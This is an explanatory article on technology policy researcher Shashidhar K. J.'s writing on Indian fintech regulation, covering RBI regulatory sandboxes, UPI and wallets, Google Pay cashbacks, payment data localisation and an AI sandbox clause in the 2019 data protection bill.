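# Shashidhar K. J. on digital regulation and AI policy in India

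## Shashidhar K. J.'s career and published work

Shashidhar K. J. is a technology policy researcher who wrote for the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), an Indian think tank, between 2019 and 2021. These writings covered fintech (financial services built on new technology, and the firms that offer them), digital payments and personal data rules. Shashidhar's most substantial known work is a May 2020 brief on regulatory sandboxes, which are time-limited tests of new products with real customers, supervised by a regulator and with some rules relaxed.

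Artificial intelligence is a minor theme. The brief mentions it as one technology that firms might test in a sandbox, and searches for Shashidhar's name with AI found no separate article. None of the eight known titles deals with general AI governance, the IndiaAI Mission (the Indian government's AI programme), international AI rules, deepfakes or the IT Rules that bind online platforms in India. Such an article may still exist, since seven of the eight titles come from ORF's topic pages on finance and payments, where a piece on deepfakes would probably not appear.

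In October 2019 Shashidhar was an Associate Fellow at ORF. Shashidhar's brief *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) gives that title in its list of participants in a discussion ORF held in Mumbai on 9 October. An undated profile, Observer Research Foundation's *Shashidhar K J*, says Shashidhar was a Visiting Fellow. That was presumably the later post, since a profile normally shows the last title someone held, but ORF gives no dates for it. The profile doesn't mention any employer before or after ORF.

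The profile lists Shashidhar's fields as technology, fintech, telecommunications, digital payments and net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. None of the eight known titles is about telecommunications or net neutrality, so either the profile reflects earlier work or Shashidhar published more than these eight pieces.

ORF dates from 1990. Land Portal's *Observer Research Foundation* describes it as non-partisan and independent, with interests ranging from security to energy and an audience of governments, businesses, academics and civil society. ORF's authors express their own views, and a notice under the sandbox brief attributes the views in it to the author. ORF has since published more on AI and finance, including a May 2024 article on AI and credit scoring by Sauradeep Bag, but such pieces are not evidence of what Shashidhar thinks.

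### The regulators, wallets and UPI

Shashidhar's account of Indian finance includes three national regulators. The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, issues banknotes, sets monetary policy, and regulates banks and payment systems. The Securities and Exchange Board of India oversees the securities markets, and the Insurance Regulatory and Development Authority of India oversees insurers and reinsurers.

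A new product does not always fall clearly under one regulator. Shashidhar gives the example of cryptocurrency, which the RBI should regulate if it is a currency and the securities board should regulate if it is a security. Fintech firms raise a similar difficulty because many of them are not banks. One participant in the Mumbai discussion argued that the RBI regulates only banks and non-bank finance companies, not fintech. Taken literally, that is an overstatement, since the RBI has long set rules for mobile wallets.

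A mobile wallet holds money that the customer loads in advance and draws down with each payment. Wallets belong to a legal category called prepaid payment instruments, which also includes smart cards and vouchers. Luhadia and Gupta (2021) explain in *Analyzing the Fintech Implications of RBI’s Mandate for Interoperability* that these instruments pay out of the value stored on or in them. Shashidhar traces the Indian wallet to the late 2000s, when companies built it after the telecoms boom and no clear rules covered it. The RBI responded with guidelines that, among other things, capped the sum a wallet could hold. The cap limited the damage that wallets could do to the wider financial system.

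The Unified Payments Interface (UPI) is India's shared system for instant payments between bank accounts. The customer links a bank account to an app, often scans a shop's QR code, and approves the payment with a PIN. The money then moves from the customer's bank account to the shop's without first being loaded into a wallet. Someone with 300 rupees in a wallet and 20,000 in the bank can spend only 300 from the wallet, but can draw on the bank balance over UPI.

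The company behind the app need not be a bank. Google Pay, the subject of one of Shashidhar's articles, is run by a non-bank. In *The Role of Nonbanks and Fintechs in Boosting India’s UPI Person-to-Merchant Transactions*, Routh (2024) reports that Indians first used UPI mainly to pay each other and now use it more to pay merchants. Routh credits non-bank firms with contributing to the growth in merchant payments through their apps, merchant services and consumer credit.

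Wallets and UPI were once more separate than they are now. At the Mumbai discussion in 2019, a participant complained that wallets had been refused access to UPI and faced more demanding identity checks, even though they held relatively small sums. Balakrishnan and Srinivasan (2025), in *UPI*, describe how by 2025 UPI's QR codes worked across banks, prepaid issuers, apps and credit cards on RuPay, India's domestic card network. They also report that UPI, which launched in 2016, handled 185 billion transactions in the financial year 2024–25, more than 83% of all retail digital payments in India. Shashidhar's known articles on payments all date from UPI's first five years.

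### From the 2019 bill to the 2023 Act

India had no comprehensive data protection law while Shashidhar was writing these pieces. The Supreme Court had declared privacy a fundamental right in 2017, and several attempts at legislation followed.

The government introduced the Personal Data Protection Bill in Parliament on 11 December 2019. According to Rai (2019), then a fellow at the think tank Carnegie India, the bill listed the grounds on which an organisation could process personal data, set duties for those that did so, and proposed a new data protection authority to regulate them. Rai thought the law's success would depend on how Parliament defined its scope and how well the state implemented it.

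The bill's scope did become unstable. CSDR's *Data Bill Feedback* (2024) recounts that a 2021 version extended the bill to non-personal data, which does not identify anyone. The government withdrew the bill in August 2022 and released a new draft, open for comment until 2 January 2023. The new draft covered only personal data and dropped data localisation, the requirement to store certain data in India. Instead, the government would name the foreign countries and territories to which firms could send data, using criteria the draft did not specify. The Digital Personal Data Protection Act followed in August 2023.

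"The Bill" in the sandbox brief is the 2019 text, which never became law. Shashidhar's latest known article appeared in April 2021, more than two years before India passed the Act, so none of this work can be a comment on it. In April 2018, before any of these bills reached Parliament, the RBI issued a separate rule on storing payment data in India.

### The publications

Shashidhar is credited on at least eight publications. One is the sandbox brief, and the rest are short commentaries that the Observer Research Foundation lists under fintech, financial inclusion and digital payments. Three are in Marathi, the main language of Maharashtra, and their titles are translated here.

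| Date | Title | Form |
|---|---|---|
| 30 July 2019 | "The 'data' tension between India and America!" | Commentary in Marathi, with Kashish Parpiani |
| 28 October 2019 | *The weaponisation of cashbacks on UPI by Google Pay* | Commentary |
| 2 April 2020 | *COVID19 will test the limits of the privacy debate* | Commentary, probably with a co-author |
| May 2020 | *Regulatory Sandboxes: Decoding India's Attempt to Regulate Fintech Disruption* | Issue brief |
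| 22 December 2020 | *The 2020s will be decade of digital lending with payments as steppingstone* | Commentary |
| 28 December 2020 | "The decade of digital lending begins" | Commentary in Marathi |
| 20 April 2021 | *RBI moves to bring more parity between fintechs and banks* | Commentary |
| 28 April 2021 | "Towards safer digital transactions…" | Commentary in Marathi |

The two pieces from 2019, which the Observer Research Foundation files under digital payments, already cover Shashidhar's two main subjects. One is about cross-border data flows and data localisation. The other is about how cashbacks, the small rewards that payment apps give their users, affect competition on a shared public system.

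The sandbox brief dates from May 2020. That is the date in its own citation, and its footnotes list websites visited in March and April of that year. ORF's web page for the brief shows 24 May 2023, which would incorrectly place it after the withdrawal of the 2019 bill.

It is also the piece whose research is easiest to trace. Shashidhar used published guidelines and surveys from several countries, spoke to RBI officials who asked for anonymity, and drew on the Mumbai discussion. The discussion was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not who said it. The 21 listed participants include executives from PayPal India, the lender Slice and Fino Payments Bank, as well as an official of the Maharashtra government, but nobody from the three national financial regulators. The industry's complaints in the brief are therefore first-hand but unattributed, and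 some of them may not be Shashidhar's own.

The title of Shashidhar's December 2020 commentary predicts that digital lending will follow digital payments and define the next decade. The Marathi piece published six days later has nearly the same title and is probably a translation. The reasoning may be that lenders can use payment records to assess borrowers who have no credit history. Shashidhar had come close to the subject in May, when the sandbox brief noted the RBI's plan for a round of tests on faster lending, using data that lenders did not ordinarily consider. This reasoning is still a guess, and only the forecast can safely be attributed to Shashidhar.

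Within weeks of the forecast, the RBI raised an alarm about the spread of digital lending platforms and fintech apps. In *The new playbook*, Karthik and Mohan took this as a sign of how closely banks and fintech firms had become involved with each other. If anything, the alarm supports the forecast, since a rush of lending apps is what a supervisor would see at the start of such a decade. But predicting that lending will grow is not an argument for lighter or heavier rules, and the title doesn't indicate that Shashidhar favoured either. The Observer Research Foundation files the English version under cyber security, internet governance and privacy, so the piece may have dealt with risks as well as growth.

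The first commentary of April 2021 almost certainly responds to changes that the RBI had announced on 7 April. Wallets would have to be interoperable, so that a customer of one company could pay a customer of another. The RBI also proposed to let customers who had passed full identity checks withdraw cash from wallets issued by non-banks, as they already could from wallets issued by banks. Inc42's *Will RBI’s Boost For Payments Banks, Wallets Break The Monopoly Of Traditional Banks?* concluded that the central bank had "in one stroke" opened a huge market to fintech firms. Shashidhar's title makes a smaller claim, since "more parity" presents the changes as a step towards equal treatment and allows that some differences remained.

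The Marathi commentary on safer transactions came eight days later. It could also be a translation, since the lending article took six days to appear in Marathi, and an article on fintech and women by Shruti Jain, another ORF contributor, took eleven in December 2019. But it could equally be a separate article, because parity between banks and fintech firms is a different subject from safe transactions. The title shows an interest in payment security but does not specify which dangers Shashidhar had in mind or who should deal with them.

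## Testing and regulating new payment services

Indian companies have often launched financial products, such as mobile wallets, before any clear rule covered them. In the May 2020 brief, Shashidhar presents the regulatory sandbox as a way for regulators to get involved earlier, while a product is still being tested. Shashidhar favours sandboxes but cautions that they don't replace consulting the industry, and that regulators also need permanent ways of talking to firms.

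The term "sandbox" comes from software, where developers run a new program cut off from critical systems so that a fault can do no damage. In a regulatory sandbox, however, the customers and their money are real, so their protection depends on the conditions of the test and on whichever rules still apply. India's insurance regulator, for example, ends a test once the product has more than 10,000 customers or has brought in more than 5 million rupees in premiums.

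The staff of an innovation office tell firms how existing rules apply to a new product, and the regulator learns what firms are building. The office runs no live tests. Shashidhar thinks such an office can settle most of the questions that regulators use sandboxes to answer, at lower cost.

Shashidhar traces the modern sandbox to Project Catalyst, which the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau started in 2012. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) set out the current model in 2015, and by the time of the brief, 46 sandbox initiatives were at various stages around the world.

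### How the RBI designed its sandbox

The RBI published its final guidelines in August 2019. To enter, a firm needed a net worth of 2.5 million rupees and had to be registered in India or licensed to operate there. An earlier draft had required twice that net worth and admitted only startups under the government's definition, which among other things requires a firm to be less than ten years old. (The main text of the brief dates this draft to April 2018, but an endnote gives April 2019, which is more plausible since the rules became final that August.) Shashidhar welcomed the looser criteria because large companies launch new products too.

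The RBI was willing to consider products such as money transfers, digital identity checks and online lending marketplaces, including ones that used blockchain or machine learning. It excluded credit registries, cryptocurrencies and anything the government or another regulator had banned.

A test would ordinarily last no more than six months, as in the UK, while Thailand, Taiwan, Malaysia and Australia allowed twelve. During the test, the RBI could relax its requirements on liquidity, board composition, management experience, financial soundness and past performance. Firms still had to protect customers' privacy, store payment data and identity records securely, and follow the rules against money laundering and terrorist financing. Relaxing the financial requirements could still hurt customers if a firm ran out of cash during a test.

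Each firm also had to work with a bank or another company that the RBI already regulated. RBI officials told Shashidhar anonymously that the RBI required this because the bank could take a successful idea to a larger market and teach the firm what the rules allow. The bank would also remain bound by existing regulations, which gave the RBI some control over the test. Shashidhar compares the rule to Hong Kong's, which lets only banks enter the central bank's sandbox but allows them to bring technology companies with them. The drawback is that a firm whose product competes with banks must first persuade a bank to sponsor it.

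The RBI admitted firms in cohorts, each with a theme. The first theme, retail payments, covered contactless payments, offline payments, and payments from basic mobile phones, which an estimated 550 million Indians still used. A theme lets the regulator pursue a particular policy aim, but a firm with a different idea has to wait. The FCA's sandbox took products from across finance. One of its 2019 entrants was a travel insurance product from the British Heart Foundation for people with cardiovascular disease. In India, that product would have had to go to the insurance regulator's separate sandbox.

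The RBI planned to have three people work with the firms. The FCA gives each test its own case officer, who helps the firm fit its business into the rules and build in safeguards. Canlon, an insurance firm, reported that this route took about a month, compared with seven to twelve months for an ordinary application. RBI officials told Shashidhar that individual case officers would cost too much. They were open to considering a helpline, but only after the first cohort had finished.

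### Evidence from other countries

Shashidhar's best figures on results come from the FCA's first cohort. About 75% of the firms finished testing, and 90% of those then launched more widely, so roughly two thirds of the cohort reached the market. More than 40% received investment during or after their tests.

These are good numbers, but they don't show that the sandbox caused the success. The FCA chooses its entrants, and it took only 29 of 99 applicants in its fifth cohort. Firms that pass this selection may be better prepared than most and might have launched anyway. The investment figure has the same problem. AssetVault, from the second cohort, said that taking part sent investors a "positive signal". If so, the sandbox may help a firm raise money without improving its product. A fairer test would compare accepted firms with applicants who narrowly missed out, but Shashidhar cites no such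 comparison.

The other main source is a 2019 survey of 31 regulators in 28 countries by the World Bank and CGAP, a research partnership on financial inclusion. The sandboxes in the survey had accepted 200 of 522 applicants (38%). Innovation hubs, which do much the same work as innovation offices, had accepted 1,390 of 1,889 (74%). Shashidhar concludes that the hubs were "far more effective". That is too strong, because the counts only measure how many firms were accepted. A hub may serve a firm by answering a few questions, while a sandbox may supervise it for months. The survey does support the narrower point that a regulator who wants to help many firms should not rely on a sandbox alone.

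Shashidhar also reports from the survey that firms gained more from guidance than from exemptions. This may well be true, but regulators answered the survey, and the chart in the brief shows which services the regulators offered, not how much firms benefited. A similar claim, that firms gained more from testing ideas on a few customers than from waivers, is based on a question that only 18 of the 31 regulators answered.

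The brief raises three objections to sandboxes, and the one about consumers is the most serious. Firms in Singapore's sandbox fall outside the usual rules for resolving disputes with customers, although they must tell customers that the product is on trial and explain the main risks. Customers may also think that the regulator endorses the firms in the sandbox and assume that they have more protection than they do. These warnings help with the first problem but could make the second worse if people mainly notice that the regulator admitted the firm.

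The second objection is that sandboxes are unfair, because an ordinary lender must always hold a minimum amount of capital and a competitor in the sandbox may not have to. Shashidhar answers by pointing to the time limit, since a permanent exemption would distort the market. The third objection is cost. Sandboxes in the survey cost from $25,000 to more than $1 million and needed between one and 25 full-time staff, which gives a regulator with few specialists a good reason to start with an innovation office.

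Many regulators set up sandboxes partly to increase competition, but Shashidhar points out that competition is not among the RBI's main legal functions. The RBI could therefore run a popular sandbox and still have no mandate to act on what it learned about competition.

### Rules, principles and the October 2019 roundtable

The brief draws heavily on ORF's Mumbai discussion. Two interns, Poorvi Bose and Shruti Jain, compiled a separate account of it, *Regulating disruption and deepening digital payments in India* (Observer Research Foundation, 2019). Several complaints in the brief appear there in nearly the same words, so comparing the two helps to separate Shashidhar's views from the participants'.

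One of these is that Indian regulation was becoming more rule-based and less principles-based. Rule-based regulation prescribes the procedures a firm must follow, while principles-based regulation sets the outcome and leaves the method to the firm. For identity checks, a rule might list the documents a wallet company must collect from each customer, whereas a principle might only require the company to keep criminals off its service.

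Shashidhar explains rules-based and principles-based regulation without choosing between them. Rules make it clear what is allowed, but firms can comply with them and still miss their purpose. Principles leave room for new methods, but firms may apply them inconsistently, can't be sure how the regulator will judge their choices, and need skilled staff to design good controls. The need for skilled staff would probably be hardest on the small firms that complain about rules.

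The example was the complaint that wallets were excluded from UPI and faced stricter identity checks. The complaint is partly justified, since a wallet's low balance limits what a customer can lose at one time. But a customer can keep refilling the wallet, so a low balance doesn't limit the total that passes through it, which matters more for money laundering. The example also fits the argument imperfectly, because the participant who raised it was objecting that wallets were treated more strictly than other services, and a regulator could correct that with a better rule.

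That is roughly what the RBI did. In 2021 it moved to make wallets interoperable, and its August directions tied what a wallet can do to how well the company knows the customer. According to Chambers' *Fintech 2026* (2026), a guide to fintech law, customers who have given only minimal details can use a wallet to buy goods and services, while those who have passed full identity checks can also transfer money and withdraw cash. This is still rule-based regulation, but the rules now vary with the risk.

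According to the brief, the participants agreed that regulation should follow the business model, not the other way round. Taken literally, this would let firms decide what the rules are for. The participants disagreed about the RBI. Those who worked for or with banks found it approachable and thought that fintech firms should partner with banks. Others felt that it did not listen enough to young firms, which often challenge the banks. Both could be right, since a regulator that deals mostly with banks will seem approachable to them.

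The participants were also concerned about new founders. Many were recent engineering graduates who knew little about the law, might not meet the entry criteria, and would be taking a risk on a product that might never launch. The participants wanted a helpline for them, and someone who understood the rules of all the financial regulators. The Observer Research Foundation also records a call for "self-regulation" in product design, because new data laws might prevent the RBI from relaxing its rules as planned.

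The brief barely mentions a second session, on digital payments in general. India then had more than 840 million debit cards but only about 4.4 million card terminals, and participants blamed the shortage on the price of the machines. They also described a lack of trust. The RBI had allowed contactless card payments under 2,000 rupees without a PIN or one-time code, and some customers became suspicious when money left their accounts so easily. This is a useful warning for any sandbox, because relaxing a rule that seems burdensome to firms may make customers less confident in the service.

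### Recommendations and cryptocurrency

The brief makes five recommendations:

- The national regulators and the states should coordinate their separate sandboxes.
- The RBI should assign more people to work closely with firms, since three officers are too few.
- Regulators should set up a formal office to follow new products and advise the firms behind them.
- They should join international networks such as the Global Financial Innovation Network, through which firms can test products across borders.
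- They should keep up with data governance and privacy law.

Right after describing the roundtable, Shashidhar writes that these "were arrived at", so they may be partly the participants' work. The conclusion is more clearly Shashidhar's own. In it, Shashidhar calls for regulators to create a feedback loop with the firms in the sandbox, and defers judgment on the sandbox itself until the first results come in.

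The RBI has since met some of the industry's requests in another form. In August 2024 it recognised a self-regulatory organisation for fintech, which develops standards and acts as an intermediary between its members and the regulator. In November 2025 it consolidated more than 9,000 circulars and guidelines into 244 directions, which Chambers expects will make the rules easier to find and follow. This should somewhat reduce the need for a helpline, but a founder with an unusual product will still want to ask someone how the rules apply.

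Another of Shashidhar's own proposals was that India should ideally allow cryptocurrency tests under a regulator's oversight. In April 2018 the RBI had barred banks and other companies it supervised from serving anyone who dealt in cryptocurrencies, and many exchanges closed or left India. The Supreme Court overturned the bar in March 2020, but the sandbox still excluded cryptocurrencies. Shashidhar feared that India would fall behind countries with friendlier rules, such as Japan and Australia.

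The argument for a supervised test is that it would give regulators evidence about products they otherwise know mainly through warnings. But Shashidhar doesn't say whether the RBI or the securities board should run it. A small test would also reveal little about speculation on volatile prices, which was the officials' main worry. It could show whether an exchange checks identities and keeps customers' money safe, but not what happens when millions of people buy in and the price collapses. The fear of falling behind in technology is also less justified than it looks, because the RBI was willing to test other uses of blockchain.

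The RBI has remained cautious, resisting private digital currencies while experimenting with the technology behind them. Chambers reported in March 2026 that the government was considering rules for stablecoins, which are digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, while the RBI preferred its own digital currency. The RBI had also announced a pilot to turn certificates of deposit, which banks use to raise short-term money, into digital tokens.

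### Results of the RBI's sandbox

Shashidhar wrote before the first cohort had produced any results, and the RBI has since completed five cohorts. The figures for the first four, and the numbers of applicants and tests in the fifth, come from the RBI's April 2025 notice, *Regulatory sandbox theme neutral on tap application facility*. The fifth cohort's only exit came in August 2025.

| Cohort | Theme | Applications | Selected for testing | Successful exits |
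|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail payments | 32 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | Cross-border payments | 27 | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Lending to small businesses | 22 | 8 | 5 |
| 4 | Financial fraud | 9 | 6 | 3 |
| 5 | Any theme | 22 | 5 | 1 |
| Total | | 112 | 33 | 19 |

The RBI selected 29% of the applications, the same share as the FCA in its fifth cohort. Of the 33 selected, 19 (58%) exited successfully. This figure is not comparable with the two thirds of the first British cohort that reached the market, because a successful exit means that the RBI found the product viable under the conditions of the test. Regulated companies may then consider adopting it, as long as they comply with the usual rules. It is not known how many of the 19 products found a market or whether they left customers better off.

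The sandbox has also been slow. The RBI opened the first cohort in November 2019, and Free Press Journal's *Six entities complete test phase in 'First Cohort' under RBI's regulatory sandbox* reported the six exits at about the time the second cohort was due to start testing, in September 2021. The first cohort therefore took around 22 months, though the pandemic explains some of the delay. The fifth cohort took almost as long without a pandemic. According to the Reserve Bank of India's press release *Regulatory Sandbox* (2024), the cohort opened in October 2023 and its tests were to begin in August 2024. The RBI announced the outcome a year later. Selection alone took nine months, longer than the six months allowed for a whole test under the original guidelines.

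Such delays could matter more to a young firm than any relaxed rule, because it has to pay its staff while it waits. They strengthen Shashidhar's case for an innovation office, which can answer firms' questions without waiting for a cohort to open. In October 2021 the RBI began letting firms apply at any time on the themes of closed cohorts, and since April 2025 it has let them apply at any time with any product within its remit. This removes the wait for a suitable theme, but selection and testing still take time.

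The Reserve Bank of India's *Regulatory Sandbox* (2025) reports that one product succeeded in the fifth cohort. It came from Indian Banks' Digital Infrastructure Company, whose partners included ICICI Bank, HDFC Bank and Yes Bank. On the company's platform, lenders advance money to small suppliers against digital tokens. This is the kind of product one would expect to succeed in a sandbox built around bank partners, but a single case proves little and doesn't settle the roundtable's worry about firms that want to compete with banks.

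### Google Pay's cashbacks and the 30% cap

Shashidhar's *The weaponisation of cashbacks on UPI by Google Pay* appeared on 28 October 2019, less than three weeks after the roundtable. The title is critical of Google Pay, but the article's text has not been found, so it is unclear whom Shashidhar thought the cashbacks harmed or whether the article called for any regulation.

Google Pay was giving users scratch cards with possible cash rewards, which Tamil Nadu stopped because the state bans lotteries. Inc42's *No More Scratch Cards For Google Pay Users In Tamil Nadu* reported that Google Pay handled 320 million transactions that August, just behind its rival PhonePe's 342 million, and credited UPI's growth to such incentives.

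Cashbacks can raise a competition problem on UPI because the apps earn so little from payments. Merchants pay no fee on an ordinary UPI transaction, so an app that gives away money needs another source of income. According to an opinion article in ThePrint, PhonePe and Google Pay could afford to lose money to win users and data, and this left the market with two main players. Customers gain from the rewards and can switch apps easily because every app runs on the same system. The harm would come later if smaller rivals gave up and the remaining apps had less reason to compete.

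In November 2020, about a year after Shashidhar's article, the National Payments Corporation of India (NPCI), which runs UPI, announced that no third-party app may handle more than 30% of UPI transactions, measured over the previous three months. An app that reaches the limit must stop signing up new users, but its existing users can keep making payments. Nothing found so far connects the cap to Shashidhar's article.

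The cap applies to an app's size, not its cashbacks, so it would restrict an app that grew large through better service but let a rich newcomer spend heavily until it reached 30%. It might still reduce cashbacks indirectly, since an app near the limit has little reason to pay for new users. Money9's *PhonePe, Google Pay may soon end offering sops to customers* (2021) reported that the research firm Bernstein expected both leading apps to cut their incentives for this reason.

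Critics attacked the cap from the start. A *Business Standard* editorial, *Promote competition*, noted that it would affect PhonePe and Google Pay but not their competitor Paytm, which counted as a wallet and not as a third-party app. An article from ICRIER, an economic policy think tank in Delhi, calls the cap arbitrary and argues that payment markets tend towards a few large firms anyway, because a network becomes more useful as more people join it. This explains the concentration but doesn't remove the risk of relying on two companies. PhonePe's co-founder Rahul Chari has dismissed that risk as "a solved engineering problem", since users can switch to another app.

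The NPCI has never enforced the cap on the two leaders. It gave existing apps until the end of 2022, then moved the deadline to the end of 2024, and then to 31 December 2026. At the end of November 2026, a third postponement was likely, according to Business Standard's *MDR delay clouds decision on Dec 31 deadline for UPI market share* (2026). Officials had hoped that a merchant fee would return first and give smaller apps money to spend on winning customers, but the fee had not returned.

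Even so, the two leaders' combined share fell from 85.1% in October 2024 to 77% in October 2026. Google Pay dropped from 37.4% to 31.9%, close to the limit, and PhonePe from 47.7% to 45.1%. Business Standard attributes the fall to smaller rivals' gains. The threat of the cap may have contributed, but competition has evidently not stopped. If the NPCI enforces the limit, PhonePe will now bear most of the burden, rather than the company Shashidhar criticised in 2019.

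## Rules on payment data and on AI that uses personal data

In April 2018 the RBI ordered payment companies to keep their records in India. Shashidhar wrote about the order in a July 2019 article with Kashish Parpiani and again in the 2020 sandbox brief. The brief also contains Shashidhar's only known remarks on AI, which concern a clause in the 2019 data protection bill that would have let firms test AI products with fewer limits on how they used personal data.

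### The RBI's order of April 2018

The Reserve Bank of India's *Storage of Payment System Data* (2018) requires every company that runs a payment system in India to store all its payment data "only in India", including data held by its vendors and intermediaries. The companies had six months to comply and had to submit an auditor's report by the end of 2018. Some companies kept their data abroad, and the RBI issued the rule to get "unfettered supervisory access" to it.

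The order did not explain what a company should do if its computers abroad processed an Indian payment. The Reserve Bank of India addressed this in *Storage of Payment System Data*, a list of questions and answers dated 26 June 2019. The data covered by the order includes customers' names, phone numbers and identity numbers, their account details, their PINs and passwords, and the amount and time of each transaction. A company may process a payment abroad, but within one business day or 24 hours, whichever is sooner, it must delete the data there and store it in India. If the customer later disputes the payment, staff abroad can look it up in the Indian records.

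The Reserve Bank of India lets companies keep a copy of the Indian part of a cross-border payment record abroad as well as in India. If someone in Pune buys something from a shop in London by card, for example, the card network can keep a copy in Britain too. If the same person pays a shop in Delhi, the network may process the payment in Singapore, but a day later the only record must be in India.

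### Shashidhar and Parpiani on localisation

Shashidhar and Parpiani (2019) published their article on 22 July, eight days before the Marathi version. They welcomed the clarification but noted that the RBI had not yet put it into a formal directive. They also wrote that the clarification came eight months after the order, but it came more than 14 months after the order and about eight months after the October 2018 compliance deadline.

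They objected that the RBI had claimed access to the data while India was still debating a privacy law, so users had no legal safeguards. That is a little too strong, because the Information Technology Act of 2000 already regulated the use of personal data, as PRS Legislative Research notes in *The Draft Digital Personal Data Protection Bill, 2022*. But their concern about the RBI's own access was reasonable, because the order put no limits on what the RBI could do with the data.

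The article also criticises the argument that localisation would improve security because police and security agencies should find it easier to reach data stored in India. Shashidhar and Parpiani reply that the agencies had no framework for accessing the data even when companies stored it locally. Another argument was domestic control. India's foreign secretary, Vijay Gokhale, had called data a new form of wealth and wanted India to be free to make its own rules. Shashidhar and Parpiani thought Indian policy relied too much on comparing data to oil, which is limited in quantity.

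The point about security agencies doesn't apply to the RBI, which supervises payment companies directly. But supervision doesn't obviously require storing the data only in India, since a complete local copy would give the RBI the same access. A 2018 draft of the data protection law called for such a copy, as a marked-up text of *Bill No. 373 of 2019* (2019) shows. Exclusive storage might make it harder for foreign governments to obtain the data, but the RBI did not give this as a reason.

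In a 2019 report on trade barriers that listed India's payment rules, the US Trade Representative argued that localisation rules often hurt local firms most, because those firms lose access to foreign services. Shashidhar and Parpiani found it hard to take the Trump administration's concern for other countries' firms seriously while it was imposing punitive trade measures of its own. The argument was still fair, and the sandbox brief later gave an example.

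By then the dispute had spread beyond data. According to press reports, the US considered capping H-1B work visas at about 15% of the annual total for any country that required data localisation. Indians received around 70% of the 85,000 visas issued each year. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo denied the reports. Shashidhar and Parpiani wanted the two governments to keep the data dispute separate from their other trade disputes, and to prevent any of these disputes from harming defence cooperation.

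They also wanted more consultation and proposed a joint working group of officials and businesses, which could start from the India-US Commercial Dialogue and the CEO Forum. Talks between the RBI and a group representing US companies had broken down in October 2018, and the group had accused the RBI of bias.

These two proposals are somewhat at odds, because both forums deal with commerce and using them would tie the data dispute more closely to trade. The authors thought the main issue was now who would make money from the data, which is hard to separate from trade. A working group would probably have done better with narrow technical questions, such as how long a company may keep data abroad after processing a payment.

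### The collapsed deal and the Mastercard restriction

In the brief, Shashidhar reports a case that a participant described at the October 2019 discussion in Mumbai. A foreign client wanted to offer fraud detection in India with a local licence holder, but needed to process the payment data on servers in Europe. The deal collapsed because compliance was expensive and India's data laws were uncertain.

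The June 2019 clarification allowed processing in Europe, so the location of the servers did not necessarily rule out the deal. The deletion rule may have been a bigger problem. A fraud detection system often needs a customer's past payments to recognise an unusual one, and a firm that must delete its European copy within a day can't build up that history there. The brief doesn't date the deal, so it may also have failed before the clarification. The case is one participant's account and can't show how common such failures were, but here a rule meant to give the authorities better oversight of payments may have kept out a service that would have made payments safer.

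The RBI went on to enforce the order against much larger companies. It restricted American Express and Diners Club from 1 May 2021 in a similar way to Mastercard, which it barred on 14 July from adding new domestic customers in India from 22 July because the company had still not complied. Existing Mastercard customers could keep using their cards, but Indian banks that relied on Mastercard needed another network for new cardholders. The RBI lifted the restriction on Mastercard in June 2022, after the company had complied.

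The order still appears to be in force. In February 2024 the RBI listed local data storage among the duties that firms must meet even inside its sandbox. *The Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023* (2023) allows firms to send personal data to any country unless the government restricts transfers there. But it leaves stricter laws on foreign transfers in place, so it doesn't exempt payment companies from the RBI's order.

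### Shashidhar's remarks on AI

The brief discusses AI in one paragraph. Shashidhar notes that the RBI's guidelines encouraged AI and machine learning products in its sandbox. The data protection bill allowed a new Data Protection Authority to create sandboxes for AI, machine learning and other emerging technology "in the public interest". Firms in these sandboxes could be exempt from having to state a clear purpose for using personal data and from limits on how much they collected and how long they kept it. Shashidhar finds it "unclear" whether the exemptions would extend to the RBI's sandbox.

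This passage shows some unease. It opens by mentioning "further anxiety" about how sandboxes would fit with the bill, and it calls the exemptions "broad". But Shashidhar doesn't argue for or against them.

Clause 40 of *Bill No. 373 of 2019* was stricter on both the authority and firms than the brief suggests. It required the authority to create a sandbox, whereas the brief says it "can". Only firms with a privacy policy certified by the authority could apply. They could stay for up to 12 months and renew twice, for a maximum of 36 months. The authority also had to set safeguards for each firm, including customers' consent and compensation, and could modify a duty instead of lifting it. Even so, Asia IP's *Sandbox for personal data protection* predicted that firms would have lower compliance costs and more flexibility in using data.

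The clause also largely answers Shashidhar's question. It offered exemptions to firms in the authority's own sandbox, so a firm in the RBI's sandbox would have had to apply to the authority as well. The bill did not specify whether the two regulators could run a joint test.

The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, complained that the bill was unclear about what kind of sandbox would be created. The Centre described a data sandbox as a "non-operational environment" in which analysts work with data, unlike the RBI's live tests.

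### An illustration: a lender tests a credit-scoring model

Suppose a lender wants to reach people with no credit history. Its AI model scores applicants using their bank transactions, phone bills and the times they make payments. The lender wants to try the model on 2,000 applicants, and doesn't yet know which of these details predict repayment.

The RBI's sandbox might accept this test, but not a credit information service, so the lender would be safer testing the model on its own loans than selling scores to other lenders.

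Under the ordinary rules in the 2019 bill, the lender would have to tell applicants why it wanted their phone bills. It could collect only the data it needed, though the test is partly meant to find out which data that is. The lender would also have to delete the data after using it for the stated purpose, but its developers would want to keep it until they could see which borrowers defaulted.

The authority's AI sandbox could have relaxed all three duties. A lender admitted only to the RBI's sandbox might be allowed to hold less cash, but not to collect extra data. A lender in both sandboxes would face different time limits, and the RBI's usual six months may be too short to learn much about a one-year loan.

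The exemptions would also have moved some of the risk to the applicants. The lender might keep sensitive details that turn out to be useless for predicting repayment, and a poor model could lead it to refuse people who would have repaid. Compensation would help only those who could show they had suffered a loss.

### What replaced the AI sandbox

The AI sandbox disappeared when the government withdrew the bill. The 2023 Act has no equivalent, but section 17 contains three exemptions that might help the lender.

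The first exemption is for research and statistics, provided nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. Under this exemption, the lender might be able to train its model on old records, but not to score a new applicant. The 2019 bill attached a similar condition to its research exemption, so a live test would have needed the AI sandbox. The rules the government issued under the Act in November 2025 also require researchers to use only the personal data they need and to keep it only as long as they need it.

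Under another exemption, the government can excuse selected firms, including startups, from having to give customers the usual notice, erase data after use, and ensure that data used to make decisions is accurate and complete. This could solve the lender's problem with keeping data, but not its problem with collecting it, because the Act still limits a customer's consent to the data necessary for the stated purpose. The exemption would also be strange for a lender, since an error in the data could lead it to refuse someone a loan.

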